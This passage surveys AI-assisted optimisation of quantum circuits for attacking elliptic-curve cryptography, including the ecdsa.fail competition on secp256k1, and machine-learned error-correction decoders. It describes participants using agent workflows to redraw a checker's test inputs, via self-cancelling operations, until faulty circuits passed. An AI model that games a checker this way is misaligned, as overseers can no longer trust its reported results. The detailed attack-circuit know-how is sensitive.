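Two Toffoli gates that share two inputs make a good example. Up to Hadamard gates, a Toffoli gate is the same as a CCZ gate, which reverses the sign of the state if its three qubits a, b and c are all 1. In eighths of a turn, its phase is

a + b + c − (a⊕b) − (a⊕c) − (b⊕c) + (a⊕b⊕c) = 4abc,

where ⊕ is the parity. If all three bits are 1, the left side is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4, and four eighths of a turn reverse the sign. If only a and b are 1, it is 2 − 2 = 0. The formula has seven parities, so the gate takes seven T gates.

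Now add a second CCZ gate, on a, b and d. The two gates take 14 T gates, but a, b and a⊕b occur in both lists and cancel. Eight parities remain:

c, a⊕c, b⊕c, a⊕b⊕c, d, a⊕d, b⊕d, a⊕b⊕d.

No two of these are equal, so simple cancellation stops here. The tensor allows one more step. Four qubits have 15 possible parities, and among all 15, each qubit occurs in eight, each pair in four and each set of three in two. These numbers are all even, so the tensor of all 15 together is zero, and adding them to the circuit changes nothing that matters. The eight parities above then cancel with their duplicates, leaving the other seven:

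a, b, a⊕b, c⊕d, a⊕c⊕d, b⊕c⊕d, a⊕b⊕c⊕d.

The original pair is equivalent to a single CCZ gate on a, b and c⊕d, because each reverses the sign exactly when a and b are both 1 and c and d differ. The replacement reduces the T-count from 14 to 7, or from 4 to 2 with gadgets. Ruiz and colleagues show AlphaTensor-Quantum making this saving in one of their benchmarks. Circuits with dozens of qubits have far more such identities, and finding the smallest number of T gates is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

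### Results from 2024 and 2025

Without gadgets, AlphaTensor-Quantum matched or beat the best earlier T-count on every benchmark small enough to process without splitting. For the smallest circuits, a theorem prover confirmed that no shorter decomposition exists.

AlphaTensor-Quantum's most striking result was for multiplication in finite fields of 2^m elements. The schoolbook method needs m² Toffoli gates. In 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a classical method that splits each input in half and uses three half-size products instead of four, so the number of multiplications grows only as about m^1.58. Starting from schoolbook circuits, AlphaTensor-Quantum found circuits whose Toffoli count grows at the same rate as in Karatsuba's method. For m = 10, it reduced the count from 100 to 46. Ruiz and colleagues knew of no earlier quantum circuit for this task that beat m².

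This multiplier would be useful against elliptic curves defined over such fields, but not against P-256 or secp256k1, which use whole numbers modulo a large prime.

The results for addition are more relevant to these attacks, since additions dominate the cost of Shor's algorithm for factoring. The best adder of 2004 used about 2n Toffoli gates for n-bit numbers. In 2018 Gidney halved this by using measurements to erase temporary results. AlphaTensor-Quantum was not given this method, but it found circuits of the same cost in about eight hours. It also matched the best human design for unary iteration, the procedure that steps through the entries of a lookup table, for tables of up to 32 entries.

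### Competition from ordinary algorithms

*Lower T-count with faster algorithms* (Vandaele, 2024) presented FastTODD, a conventional program that adds one vector to a chosen set of parities so that the tensor stays the same but some parities become equal and cancel. Without gadgets for Toffoli gates, FastTODD matched or beat AlphaTensor-Quantum on all but one of the general benchmarks, usually within a minute. It did worse on most of the finite-field multipliers because it improves an existing circuit, while AlphaTensor-Quantum builds a new one from the tensor.

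Vandaele derived a general Karatsuba-like rule for those multipliers by hand. It needs 42 Toffoli gates for m = 10, compared with the AI's 46, although the AI does better for m = 5, 7 and 9. The rule also works at sizes far too large for the AI to handle. For m = 512 it gives 19,683 Toffoli gates, while the schoolbook method needs 262,144.

Language models have since improved FastTODD itself. At each step the program has many valid moves, and a fixed rule picks the one that removes the most T gates in that step, but sometimes picking the smallest reduction leads to a better final circuit. Fisher, Khrulkov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization*, had two language models repeatedly rewrite the program that chooses the moves. A separate checker recomputes the tensor and rejects any wrong circuit that a badly written program produces.

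| T gates, without Toffoli gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum | FastTODD | FastTODD with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit adder | 139 | 119 | 117 |
| Hamming15 (high) | 773 | 639 | 631 |
| Finite-field multiplier, m = 10 | 196 | 173 | 157 |
| Finite-field multiplier, m = 64 | Not attempted | 3,815 | 3,729 |

Across 16 multipliers, the T-count was on average 7.0% below the lowest value that Fisher and colleagues list for other methods. It was below the lowest listed value on only two of 25 other benchmarks, by about 1% each.

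For the multiplier with m = 32, 70 of the 98 T gates saved came from tuning FastTODD's settings with an ordinary numerical search, before the language models had revised any programs. FastTODD alone reached 1,275 T gates, and the best of eight starting programs, which already included this tuning, reached 1,205. The search then tried 360 revised programs and lowered the count to 1,177.

The T-count can also be the wrong thing to minimise. Vandaele's rule for m = 64 takes 729 Toffoli gates, which is equivalent to 1,458 T gates if each Toffoli counts as two, or 2,916 if each counts as four. Both figures for this hand-made circuit are lower than the optimised circuit's 3,729 T gates. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that building these multipliers directly from Toffoli gates may take fewer resources. Estimates for attacks on RSA and elliptic curves already use Toffoli counts.

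### Reproducing AlphaTensor-Quantum and avoiding retraining

AlphaTensor-Quantum needs new training for each family of circuits. *Reusability Report* (Zen, Nägele and Marquardt, 2025) tested whether others could reproduce AlphaTensor-Quantum's results and whether a single agent could handle circuits it had not been trained on.

DeepMind had released only parts of its code, with example tensors for three small circuits. Zen and colleagues reproduced all three results without gadgets, but only one with gadgets. The other two circuits came out at 12 T gates instead of 4, and doubling two of the training settings reduced the counts to 8 and 10. Zen and colleagues had a single graphics processor and think that further tuning would probably bring the counts down to DeepMind's.

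They then trained a general agent on random circuits of five to eight qubits and tested it on 1,000 new circuits of each size. It took about 20 seconds per circuit, without retraining. They compared it with TODD, the slower predecessor of FastTODD, run after a standard simplification program. The agent had a lower average T-count at five and six qubits. At eight qubits its average was higher, and it improved only about 23% of the circuits. The comparison favoured the agent because it could use gadgets and TODD could not.

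A version of the general agent trained only on random tensors with known decompositions, without any reinforcement learning, did better than expected. It matched DeepMind's figures on all three example circuits, with and without gadgets. Training on good examples may therefore account for much of the agent's performance, at least on small circuits.

### ZX-diagrams and code states

Other researchers apply reinforcement learning to ZX-diagrams, which represent a quantum computation as a network of nodes with phases attached. Rules allow local changes to the network that preserve the computation. For example, two connected nodes of the same type merge into one and their phases add, so two T gates that meet in this way become a Clifford gate. The order of the changes is hard to choose because a step that looks useless can make a large simplification possible later.

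Nägele and Marquardt (2023), in *Optimizing ZX-Diagrams with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to choose the steps. It clearly outperformed a greedy strategy, simulated annealing (a standard random search) and the best hand-made algorithms, and it also worked on diagrams much larger than those it had trained on. *Reinforcement Learning Based Quantum Circuit Optimization via ZX-Calculus* (2025) applies the approach to circuit optimisation. An agent that carries over to larger problems would be valuable for attack circuits, where training at full size is infeasible, but a larger diagram is still far from a complete point addition.

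QuSynth, another tool that combines reinforcement learning with tree search, prepares the starting states of error-correcting codes. It represents each state as a graph and removes the edges one by one with two-qubit Clifford gates. Running the steps in reverse prepares the state. The largest example was a 144-qubit code, far too large for earlier methods that guarantee an optimal circuit. QuSynth used up to 2.5 times fewer two-qubit gates than previous approaches. These circuits contain no T or Toffoli gates, so the saving would reduce the resources needed for error correction but not the number of T or Toffoli gates in the attack itself.

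### Routing

On chips whose qubits interact only with their neighbours, a router brings distant qubits together by inserting SWAP gates. Each SWAP exchanges two neighbouring qubits and takes three CNOT gates. The usual baseline is SABRE, a heuristic that chooses each SWAP based on the gates that come next.

Learned routers have mostly handled very small circuits. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Calibration-Aware Quantum Circuit Routing* (2026) trains agents to account for error rates measured on IBM chips and compares them with the best of 20 SABRE runs. The test circuits have 5, 8 or 10 qubits, few enough for the errors to be simulated exactly.

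A different approach is to let an AI agent rewrite the heuristic. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports an experiment on 26 circuits for a 20-qubit IBM design. Standard SABRE added 64,137 gates in total, or 53,418 with more trials. The agent first rewrote SABRE in a faster language with random restarts, which added 36,435. A new router that looked further ahead reduced this to 24,228. In the next session the agent tried beam search, which explores several promising sequences of SWAPs at once, and the total fell to about 12,000. On the 15 circuits that later papers also report, the agent's router added 29% fewer gates than the best published results. Beam search was already a known routing method, so the agent's contribution was to implement and tune it well.

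It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to a larger chip. *Circuit compilation in the quspect quantum SDK* (2026) tests another beam-search router on 24 circuits and three devices. The router inserted 75% fewer SWAPs than a recent version of SABRE on the 20-qubit design, 27% fewer on Google's larger Willow chip, and 13% fewer on IBM's Heron. A second scheme, reimplemented for the study, inserted 49% fewer SWAPs than SABRE on the 20-qubit design but was 11% worse on Heron.

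These comparisons count gates but do not give each router the same running time, even though SABRE improves when it has time for more trials. *Divide-et-impera Heuristic-based Randomized Search for the Qubit Routing Problem* (2025) compares two routers under equal time limits of 10 to 60 seconds, but both are hand-written heuristics. With 20 seconds each, the paper's method inserted fewer SWAPs than SABRE on most circuits and more on a few. A learned router would need the same kind of test, with its training time also reported.

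Even a clear improvement in routing would have little effect on an attack. The surface-code and atomic machines in the resource estimates use lattice surgery and movable atoms instead of SWAP gates, so a router trained to save SWAPs on a current chip solves a different problem.

### Language models that write circuits for ciphers

Language models can also write circuits from scratch. In *Quantum Circuit Optimization with LLMs under a Structured Guideline*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled a guideline of techniques that experts use to build quantum circuits for block ciphers, which encrypt data with a shared secret key. They gave a general-purpose language model this guideline and the description of one cipher at a time. The model wrote two circuits for each cipher, one to minimise the number of qubits and one to minimise the number of successive layers of Toffoli gates. The researchers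 accepted a circuit's qubit and layer counts only if it reproduced the cipher's published test values.

For ciphers that already had manually optimised circuits, the new circuits had comparable resource counts. The model was not given the earlier results, though its training data may have included some of them. This is less of a concern for the six ciphers with no previously reported circuit, including CRAFT and QARMA, but those have no human design to compare with.

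Block ciphers do not depend on factoring or discrete logarithms, so these circuits do not help break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. The experiment is relevant because it automates a type of expert work that attack estimates depend on. People again supplied the optimisation techniques, and automation mainly saved labour.

### Whether the savings carry over to an attack

The smaller of Google's two circuits for secp256k1, measured by qubits, is far larger than anything in these tests.

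| Circuit | Qubits | Expensive gates before optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits of Zen and colleagues | 5 to 8 | At most 72 T gates |
| Hamming15 (high), AlphaTensor-Quantum | Pieces of under 60 | 351 Toffoli gates |
| Multiplier with m = 64, Fisher and colleagues | 192 | 5,103 T gates |
| Google's attack on secp256k1 | 1,200 | Up to 90 million Toffoli gates |

A better adder would make the whole attack more efficient, because it would save gates every time the computation adds. The largest adder in Gidney's 2025 circuit for RSA-2048 is 33 bits, which is not hopelessly far from the adders of up to 10 bits that AlphaTensor-Quantum optimised.

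These blocks already have very good designs. AlphaTensor-Quantum halved the T-gate count of the 2004 adder, but when Ruiz and colleagues started it from Gidney's 2018 design, it got no lower than his count. It also failed to lower the existing count for the lookup circuits. The published tests therefore suggest that an attack circuit already using these designs would gain little or nothing from the tool.

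Savings within pieces of a circuit can also disappear when the pieces are reassembled. Ruiz and colleagues split benchmark circuits of more than 60 qubits into pieces and optimised each one separately. They report that AlphaTensor-Quantum beat earlier methods on the pieces, but several of the reassembled circuits were worse than the best known versions. One had 199 T gates, while the best known version had 165. Splitting the circuits had presumably prevented some gates in different pieces from cancelling.

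Many of the reductions also require more qubits. FastTODD cut the 8-bit adder from 173 T gates to 119 by replacing 37 Hadamard gates with 37 extra qubits, in a circuit that originally had 24 qubits. Without extra qubits, it reduced the count only to 170. Adding qubits to save gates is usually a bad trade for an attacker, because extra logical qubits enlarge the machine more than extra gates do.

The largest circuit in Vandaele's main comparison was a block cipher on 640 qubits with 39,744 T gates. FastTODD had not finished after a day of computing. By then it had removed 2.8% of the T gates but added nearly 12,000 qubits. Without the extra qubits, it removed 0.2%. The program's worst-case running time grows as n⁴m³ for n qubits and m T gates. By that formula, a point addition with a million Toffoli gates on 1,200 qubits would take tens of millions of times as long as this cipher.

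Tools such as AlphaTensor-Quantum and FastTODD have to preserve the function they start with, so they cannot discover some of the best ideas for shrinking attack circuits. Gidney's approximate arithmetic for RSA-2048, for example, computes a slightly different function from the exact one. AI agents that design a complete point addition, as in the open competition for secp256k1, have more freedom to change the arithmetic.

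## An open competition to shrink the quantum circuit that attacks Bitcoin's curve

On 30 May 2026 Eigen Labs, a company that builds on Ethereum, opened a public competition called ecdsa.fail to find the quantum circuit that needs the fewest resources for point addition on secp256k1. ECDSA is the signature scheme that Bitcoin and Ethereum use with this curve. Both people and AI agents could take part. Google had announced such a circuit two months earlier but kept it secret, which prompted the competition.

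### Google's secret circuit

In their March 2026 paper on attacking secp256k1, Babbush and colleagues reported that one version of the point addition needs at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another needs at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Instead of the circuits, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of someone proving that they know two numbers that add up to 5 without revealing whether these are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

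Google kept its circuit secret while proving that the circuit had passed a public checking program's 9,024 tests within the stated limits on qubits and gates. It ran the program inside software that produces a short certificate of the run, which anyone can verify.

The program derives the inputs from a hash of the circuit, a fingerprint that changes unpredictably whenever the circuit does, so Google could not pick easy ones. A circuit that fails on 1% of all inputs would pass with probability 0.99^9024, or about 2^-131. Finding a version that passed by luck would take more attempts than there are steps in a classical attack on the curve.

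In April, Trail of Bits exploited flaws in Google's software to produce a proof, valid under Google's verifier, of an impossible circuit that performed point addition with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. One flaw let a circuit use Toffoli gates that the program did not count, and another let it erase qubits, which a reversible computation cannot do. Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits stresses that the scientific claims were unaffected. But a reader with only the original certificate could not have told a real improvement from a forged one.

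### Schrottenloher's reconstruction

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the Inria centre in Rennes, published a full description of circuits that need similar resources. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated him the same day. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that his team had revealed the main idea four months before the proof, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm that also depends on multiplication. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and combined their ideas.

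To add two points, a circuit has to calculate the slope of the line through them, (y₁ − y₂)/(x₁ − x₂), and dividing modulo a large prime is by far the most resource-intensive step. Circuits do this with versions of Euclid's algorithm, which shrinks a pair of numbers step by step. Because a quantum circuit must be able to run backwards, it has to keep a record of each step. According to Trail of Bits, an established family of designs uses about 512 extra qubits for this record.

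The newer method first shrinks the pair on its own, recording each decision, and then replays those decisions on the number to be divided. The circuit no longer has to store the two growing numbers that the extended Euclidean algorithm maintains, and it can keep the record of decisions in the space that the shrinking pair frees.

One of Schrottenloher's two circuits uses 1,192 qubits and 2.39 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,446 qubits and 1.86 million Toffoli gates. These figures exclude the table lookups that an attack also needs.

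### The rules and the leaderboard

Eigen Labs built the competition on the checking program Google released. An entry's score is its peak number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates it executes, and the lowest score wins. Every accepted entry becomes public, so others can build on it. In the first eight weeks, more than 100 people took part, and the organisers' system accepted 412 of 826 entries.

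| Date in 2026 | Entry | Peak qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | Starting circuit | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| 26 July | Best score | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.496 billion |
| 26 July | Fewest qubits | 825 | 489 million | 404 billion |
| By 10 September | Best score | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.259 billion |
| By 10 September | Fewest qubits | 813 | Not reported | Not reported |
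| 14 October | Few qubits at moderate cost | 893 | At most 2.7 million | At most 2.4 billion |

The score fell by a factor of 7.2 in the eight weeks to 26 July. By then, the circuit's score had just dropped below half of Google's lower score of 2.99 billion. Matching Google's score took a reduction by a factor of 3.6, and the remaining factor of 2 was an improvement on it.

The October entry may be the most useful to an attacker, even though it does not have the best score, because the number of logical qubits largely determines the size of the machine. Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (2026) reports that the entry stays within Google's Toffoli limit. In July, the lowest Toffoli count among entries below 1,000 qubits was 28.8 million, at least ten times that of the October entry. In Bitcoin We Trust's *The Quantum Clock Just Jumped Forward* (2026) credits the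 October entry to a group led by Jieyi Long of Theta Labs, who is also the lead author of the competition's paper.

Ivezic examines a claim that the new circuit would cut the number of physical qubits by 25%. The circuit uses 24% fewer logical qubits than Google's smaller circuit, but the number of physical qubits would fall by as much only if the magic-state factories and workspace shrank in the same proportion, and nothing in the circuit makes them shrink.

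### How much the agents contributed

Participants typically had language-model agents propose a change, test it and repeat, sometimes for long periods without supervision. Some used a coordinating agent to assign one idea to each of several other agents, or had models from different companies check each other's conclusions. The participants themselves mostly chose directions, supplied background knowledge and stepped in when a search stalled.

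The best evidence of what the agents could do alone is their failure to apply the record-and-replay method to point addition. The paper describing the method had been public for months, but Long and colleagues found no sign that any agent had made the connection. Entries began to use the method only after Schrottenloher had shown how. The agents then implemented and refined it quickly, and it cut the best-scoring circuits from about 2,000 qubits to 1,168. The organisers point out that the competition was only days old when his paper appeared and that few people had joined, so the agents had little time to find the connection.

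Other large improvements started from published work. The circuits from the last weeks before 26 July derive from TrailMix, an open design by Trail of Bits, and the 825-qubit circuit uses a register-sharing method that Luo and colleagues described in April.

Most of the agents' work was on a smaller scale. Long and colleagues classified 400 accepted changes by their main mechanism:

- 244 removed redundant work, mostly by narrowing a comparison or sum to the bits that matter.
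- 50 reused qubits more tightly.
- 84 used some other circuit technique, and only two of these replaced an algorithm.
- 19 did not improve the circuit at all, and only drew a new set of test inputs.
- 3 were neutral.

These are counts of changes, not of savings. The rare structural changes often moved the score much further than the routine ones.

The entry that lowered the score to 1.259 billion is the clearest case of agents helping to find a new structure. Earlier circuits had to compare two 256-bit numbers at each step of the division to find the larger. The new circuit, called ping-pong, uses only the last two bits of each number. It keeps both numbers odd and updates them alternately. If they leave the same remainder when divided by 4, it replaces the number being updated with half their sum. Otherwise, it replaces it with half their difference.

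The paper's example computes 1/5 modulo 13. Starting from (13, 5) and updating the right-hand number first, the pair becomes

(13, 9), (11, 9), (11, −1), (5, −1), (5, −3), (1, −3), (1, −1).

The record of sums and differences is + + − + − + +. Replaying it modulo 13 on the pair (0, 1), where halving means multiplying by 7, gives

(0, 7), (10, 7), (10, 5), (1, 5), (1, 2), (8, 2), (8, 5).

The left-hand number of the shrinking pair ended at 1, so the answer is the left-hand result, 8. This checks out, since 5 × 8 = 40 leaves remainder 1. The low-bit test and the replay were both already in the literature. A participant working with agents combined them and fixed the order of the updates.

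Ping-pong uses 26% fewer Toffoli gates than the circuit it came from, but 15% more qubits. This trade improves its score, although the extra qubits require a larger machine.

The agents' contribution cannot be separated from the people's, because there was no comparison group without agents, participants chose their own tools and budgets, and many failed attempts were never recorded publicly. Long and colleagues acknowledge this, and define an "agent-identified" optimisation as one that surfaced in a workflow with agents, whether or not an agent invented it.

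The organisers have also put the agents' result at 13 times better than the published state of the art. That figure depends heavily on the baseline:

| Compared with | July circuit | Ping-pong circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The competition's starting circuit | 7.2 times better | 8.5 times better |
| Google's better-scoring circuit | 2.0 times better | 2.4 times better |

The ping-pong circuit is 13 times better only if the baseline is about 16 billion, which is higher than the competition's starting point. The claim presumably refers to an older design from before Google's announcement, in which case Google's researchers and Schrottenloher had already made most of the gain credited to the agents. The like-for-like gain over Google's circuit or Schrottenloher's is smaller still, at about 1.5 times. That figure is for a version of the July circuit that can take its points from a lookup table, as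 an attack requires, and that scores 1.96 billion after an allowance for errors.

A large multiple helps Eigen Labs and its co-authors promote "open autoresearch", their name for this kind of competition, as a general way to do science. It also helps the many co-authors who work for cryptocurrency projects and want these networks to move to post-quantum cryptography soon. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation helped to organise the competition and is also a co-author of Google's paper. The competition's paper is more careful than the slogan and does not claim that its circuits formally beat Google's.

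### WarpSpeed and approximate circuits

The company doubleAI gave its AI system, WarpSpeed, the same task. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, which reports the company's account, the system produced a circuit with 993,181 Toffoli gates and 1,205 qubits, for a score of 1.20 billion. The two researchers on the project acknowledge that they had no deep expertise in quantum computing. The system worked on exact and approximate versions of the problem in parallel and reused what it learned from each in the others.

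The best public entry at the time scored 1.49 billion, so WarpSpeed improved on it by about 20%. The company correctly describes this as two and a half orders of magnitude more than the median improvement over the previous month, which was only 0.05%. Public entries later came within about 5% of WarpSpeed's score.

doubleAI did not enter the circuit, since that would have made it public, and released a zero-knowledge proof instead. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much WarpSpeed took from the public entries. The company has a commercial reason to stress how little its staff knew: doubleAI markets what it calls "Artificial Expert Intelligence", systems meant to surpass human experts in fields where expertise is scarce. Even so, the result fits with the competition itself, where enthusiasts from unrelated fields worked alongside specialists. Someone who can run agents against a reliable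 checker seems to need much less knowledge of quantum circuits than before, at least once experts have published the main ideas.

WarpSpeed's circuit, like Google's and most of the competition's, gives the wrong sum for a small fraction of inputs. Shor's algorithm tolerates this because it adds points for a vast number of inputs in superposition. The inputs with correct sums still interfere to produce the pattern that reveals the key, while those with wrong sums add noise and lower the chance of success. An attacker can check any candidate key d by computing dG and comparing it with the public key, so after a failed run they only need to run the algorithm again.

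Designers can therefore leave out circuitry that is rarely needed, such as the part that handles a carry that almost never occurs. The July circuit fails on 0.192% of random inputs, so it has about one chance in 34 million of passing all 9,024 tests. Participants got past the checker by adding operations that cancel each other out, which changes the hash and therefore the test inputs. They tried variants until one passed. About half of the changes that Long and colleagues audited included redrawing the test inputs in this way.

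### From one addition to a whole attack

Google's design processes two 256-bit exponents in windows of 16 bits, which gives 32 additions. The first is unnecessary because the circuit can write the looked-up point straight into the register. Classical computation at the end replaces another three, leaving 28.

The scored circuits cannot simply be run 28 times, because the competition supplies one of the two points as ordinary data. In the attack that point comes out of a lookup table and is itself in superposition. Long and colleagues adapted the July circuit accordingly, which brought it to 1,162 qubits and 1,684,161 Toffoli gates, lookups included. The whole attack then takes

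28 × 1,684,161 ≈ 47 million Toffoli gates.

Google allows 25 more qubits for a whole attack than for one addition. With the same allowance, the attack would need about 1,190 logical qubits. It would use about half as many Toffoli gates as Google's 1,200-qubit version, so at Google's assumed speed it would take 12 minutes instead of 23 on a machine of about the same size. If errors in the 28 additions add up, about 5% of inputs would give wrong results, and the attacker would need slightly more runs on average.

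This is still a calculation about logical qubits. Nobody has assembled the 28 additions into a complete attack circuit and tested it. Adding the lookups made the circuit's list of operations 23 times longer, mostly with gates that don't count toward the score.

Eli Ben-Sasson, the chief executive of StarkWare, some of whose staff took part, went further in The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). He said that if the resources needed to break this cryptography have halved, every predicted date for a quantum attack has to move earlier too. The July result hardly supports that, because the dates depend mostly on building the machine, and a shorter run does not make it much easier to build. The 893-qubit circuit is better evidence for his view.

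IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, has extended the estimate to physical qubits. In *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) started from Schrottenloher's circuits and reduced the whole attack to about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates. They then compiled every component for IonQ's planned machine, using their software and manual layout work. The attack would need 19,397 physical qubits. Each run would take 25.7 days and have an estimated 63% chance of success, so the attack would take about 41 days on average to succeed.

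The product of logical qubits and Toffoli gates is 58 billion for IonQ's attack and 56 billion for the one based on the July circuit. IonQ's specialist team started from the same open design as the more than 100 competitors and their agents and achieved about the same result, which suggests that experts could have achieved much of the competition's gain.

IonQ's physical estimate also depends far more on hardware design than on the arithmetic. A faster way to make and use magic states cut the time for each gate that needs them by a factor of 31. The machine does not exist yet. In Bitcoin We Trust reports that the company plans to reach 20,000 physical qubits by 2028, and doubts that anyone could keep so many stable for nearly a month. IonQ, which also sells quantum-security products, presented the study as a sign that migration to post-quantum cryptography is urgent.

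### Whether to publish attack circuits

Babbush and colleagues argue that quantum computing has advanced far enough that researchers should stop publishing the details of better attacks. Security researchers normally report a flaw to the product's maker first and publish after there has been time to fix it. Replacing a blockchain's cryptography takes years, so a published circuit could help attackers before defenders are ready. Gidney, one of the co-authors, estimates the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at between 10% and 50%, which he considers high enough that people in security should act.

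The same paper argues that defenders need trustworthy estimates to judge how soon to migrate. Exaggerated estimates also do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, which a false alarm could damage much as an attack would. The zero-knowledge proof was meant to give defenders the estimates while keeping the method from attackers.

The certificate did not satisfy everyone. Three days after the paper appeared, si...@hoerder.net (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, asked on a public mailing list about post-quantum cryptography whether anyone had reviewed the attack independently. The writer usually doubted attacks whose details are withheld, but took this one seriously because its authors were well known and Google seemed to have brought its own migration deadline forward because of it. The authors' reputation and Google's behaviour therefore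 persuaded this defender more than the certificate did.

By June Gidney had concluded that withholding was a mistake. He gives three reasons:

- *Secrecy attracts attention.* Quantum computing is a small field, and announcing a hidden solution could multiply the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold. He names the new competition as a direct consequence of the paper.
- *Knowing that a solution exists helps others find it.* They no longer have to wonder whether the search is hopeless.
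- *A proof identifies the people who know the secret.* Once machines capable of the attack exist, criminals or governments could try to force it out of them.

Trail of Bits takes a position in between. It accepts delaying disclosure while defenders install a fix, typically for 30 days with ordinary software, but argues that a proof cannot replace eventual disclosure because others need to read the work to check and improve it.

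Events so far support Gidney's view. The secret lasted two months, while migration takes years and no machine can yet run the circuit. Open publication also gave defenders a circuit to work from, which the proof could not. IonQ's engineers used Schrottenloher's published circuit to work out the resources an attack would need on their own hardware, whereas Cain and colleagues had only Google's totals and had to guess what share of the gates went into table lookups. The argument for secrecy would be stronger if a capable machine were close to completion and a better circuit could determine whether it was large enough. Anyone who found such a circuit then would have little reason to announce it, with or without a proof.

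## Experiments on tuning quantum error correction with machine learning

A smaller attack circuit needs fewer logical qubits, and better error correction reduces the number of physical qubits needed for each one. Researchers have used machine learning and automated search to decode errors, adjust a chip's control settings, find codes and their error-checking circuits, and lay out logical qubits on a machine. Only part of this work has run on real hardware. The largest surface code in Google's experiments has distance 7, so results for the larger distances that an attack needs come from simulation.

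### From lower error rates to fewer qubits

The error-suppression factor, Λ, is the factor by which the logical error rate falls each time the code distance d increases by two. By the usual rule of thumb, the logical error rate per cycle is 0.1 × Λ^(−(d+1)/2). Reaching a rate of 10^-13 therefore requires Λ^((d+1)/2) to be at least 10^12.

If Λ is 2.0, (d+1)/2 must be at least 12/log₁₀(2), or 39.9. Rounding up to 40 gives a distance of 79 and about 12,500 physical qubits per logical qubit. If Λ is 2.4, the minimum is 31.6, and rounding up to 32 gives a distance of 63 and about 7,900 physical qubits. Raising Λ by 20% therefore reduces the number of physical qubits by about 36%.

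Those two values of Λ are only illustrative. For Google's hardware, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* gives a Λ of 2.04 with a conventional decoder and 2.18 with AlphaQubit, a neural network. In *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction*, Jin, Yelin and Gu (2026) simulated a better chip, with a physical error rate of 0.15%, and compared their neural decoder, Rapids, with two conventional ones. The table converts all these factors in the same way.

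| Decoder | Source of errors | Λ | Distance for 10^-13 | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | None | 2.0 | 79 | 12,481 |
| Illustrative | None | 2.4 | 63 | 7,937 |
| Correlated matching | Google hardware | 2.04 | 77 | 11,857 |
| AlphaQubit | Google hardware | 2.18 | 71 | 10,081 |
| Union-find | Simulation | About 2.5 | 61 | 7,441 |
| Matching | Simulation | 3.5 | 45 | 4,049 |
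| Rapids | Simulation | 4.4 | 37 | 2,737 |

On the hardware figures, the neural decoder would save 15% of the qubits. The evidence is fairly weak, because the gap between the two decoders is only 0.14 and the uncertainty on AlphaQubit's factor is 0.09. The larger differences in the simulated rows also depend on which conventional decoder is the baseline. Rapids needs 63% fewer qubits than union-find, a fast but inaccurate method, and 32% fewer than matching.

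Attack estimates generally assume a much higher Λ, of about 10. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues, 2026) traces this value to the performance of matching decoders. Raising Λ from 10 to 12 would save only about 14% of the qubits, before rounding code distances to whole numbers. Tuning therefore seems to matter much more for bringing real chips up to the performance the estimates assume than for lowering the estimates.

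### Learned decoders

The standard decoder, minimum-weight perfect matching, pairs up the places where check results changed and looks for the most likely set of errors that would explain them. In its basic form, it treats bit flips and phase flips as unrelated. Correlated matching accounts for errors that cause both.

A learned decoder is a neural network trained on millions or billions of examples, each pairing check results with a label for whether the logical qubit flipped. The network can pick up patterns that the matching model leaves out, including quirks of a particular chip. AlphaQubit, which Google published in 2024, could also use the analogue measurement signals that the chip converts into 0s and 1s. But it took about 24 microseconds to decode a cycle, while a superconducting chip completes one in about a microsecond.

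*A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaQubit 2, the successor to AlphaQubit. The original ran its most computationally intensive layers once per cycle, and could do so only after the previous cycle had finished. The new network compresses several cycles into one step and processes many steps in parallel, which made it 9.6 times faster at distance 11. A smaller version, AlphaQubit 2-RT, is another six times faster. It decodes a cycle in under a microsecond on Google's AI processors, but its logical error rate at distance 11 is about twice that of the full network.

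Senior and colleagues tested AlphaQubit 2 in two settings:

- *Recorded hardware data.* On data from Google's Willow chip at distances 3, 5 and 7, it matched the original AlphaQubit and made fewer errors than Libra, a conventional decoder that combines many matching solutions. The decoding took place after the experiment.
- *Simulation.* At distance 23 and a physical error rate of 0.15%, its logical error rate was 7.3 × 10^-11 per cycle. It clearly beat matching there, but came out about level with Libra.

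The different results against Libra make sense because the conventional decoder can model the noise in a simulation but not all the noise on a real chip.

Gu and colleagues tested a different design, Cascade, which applies the same small set of learned rules at every position in the code. In simulations of surface codes with distances from 7 to 19 and a physical error rate of 0.2%, Λ was 5.0 for plain matching, 7.8 for correlated matching and 8.4 for Cascade. Cascade reached a logical error rate of about 10^-9 at distance 15, while plain matching needed distance 19, so Cascade used about 40% fewer qubits. Compared with correlated matching, Cascade would save only about 14% of the qubits at a target logical error rate of 10^-13.

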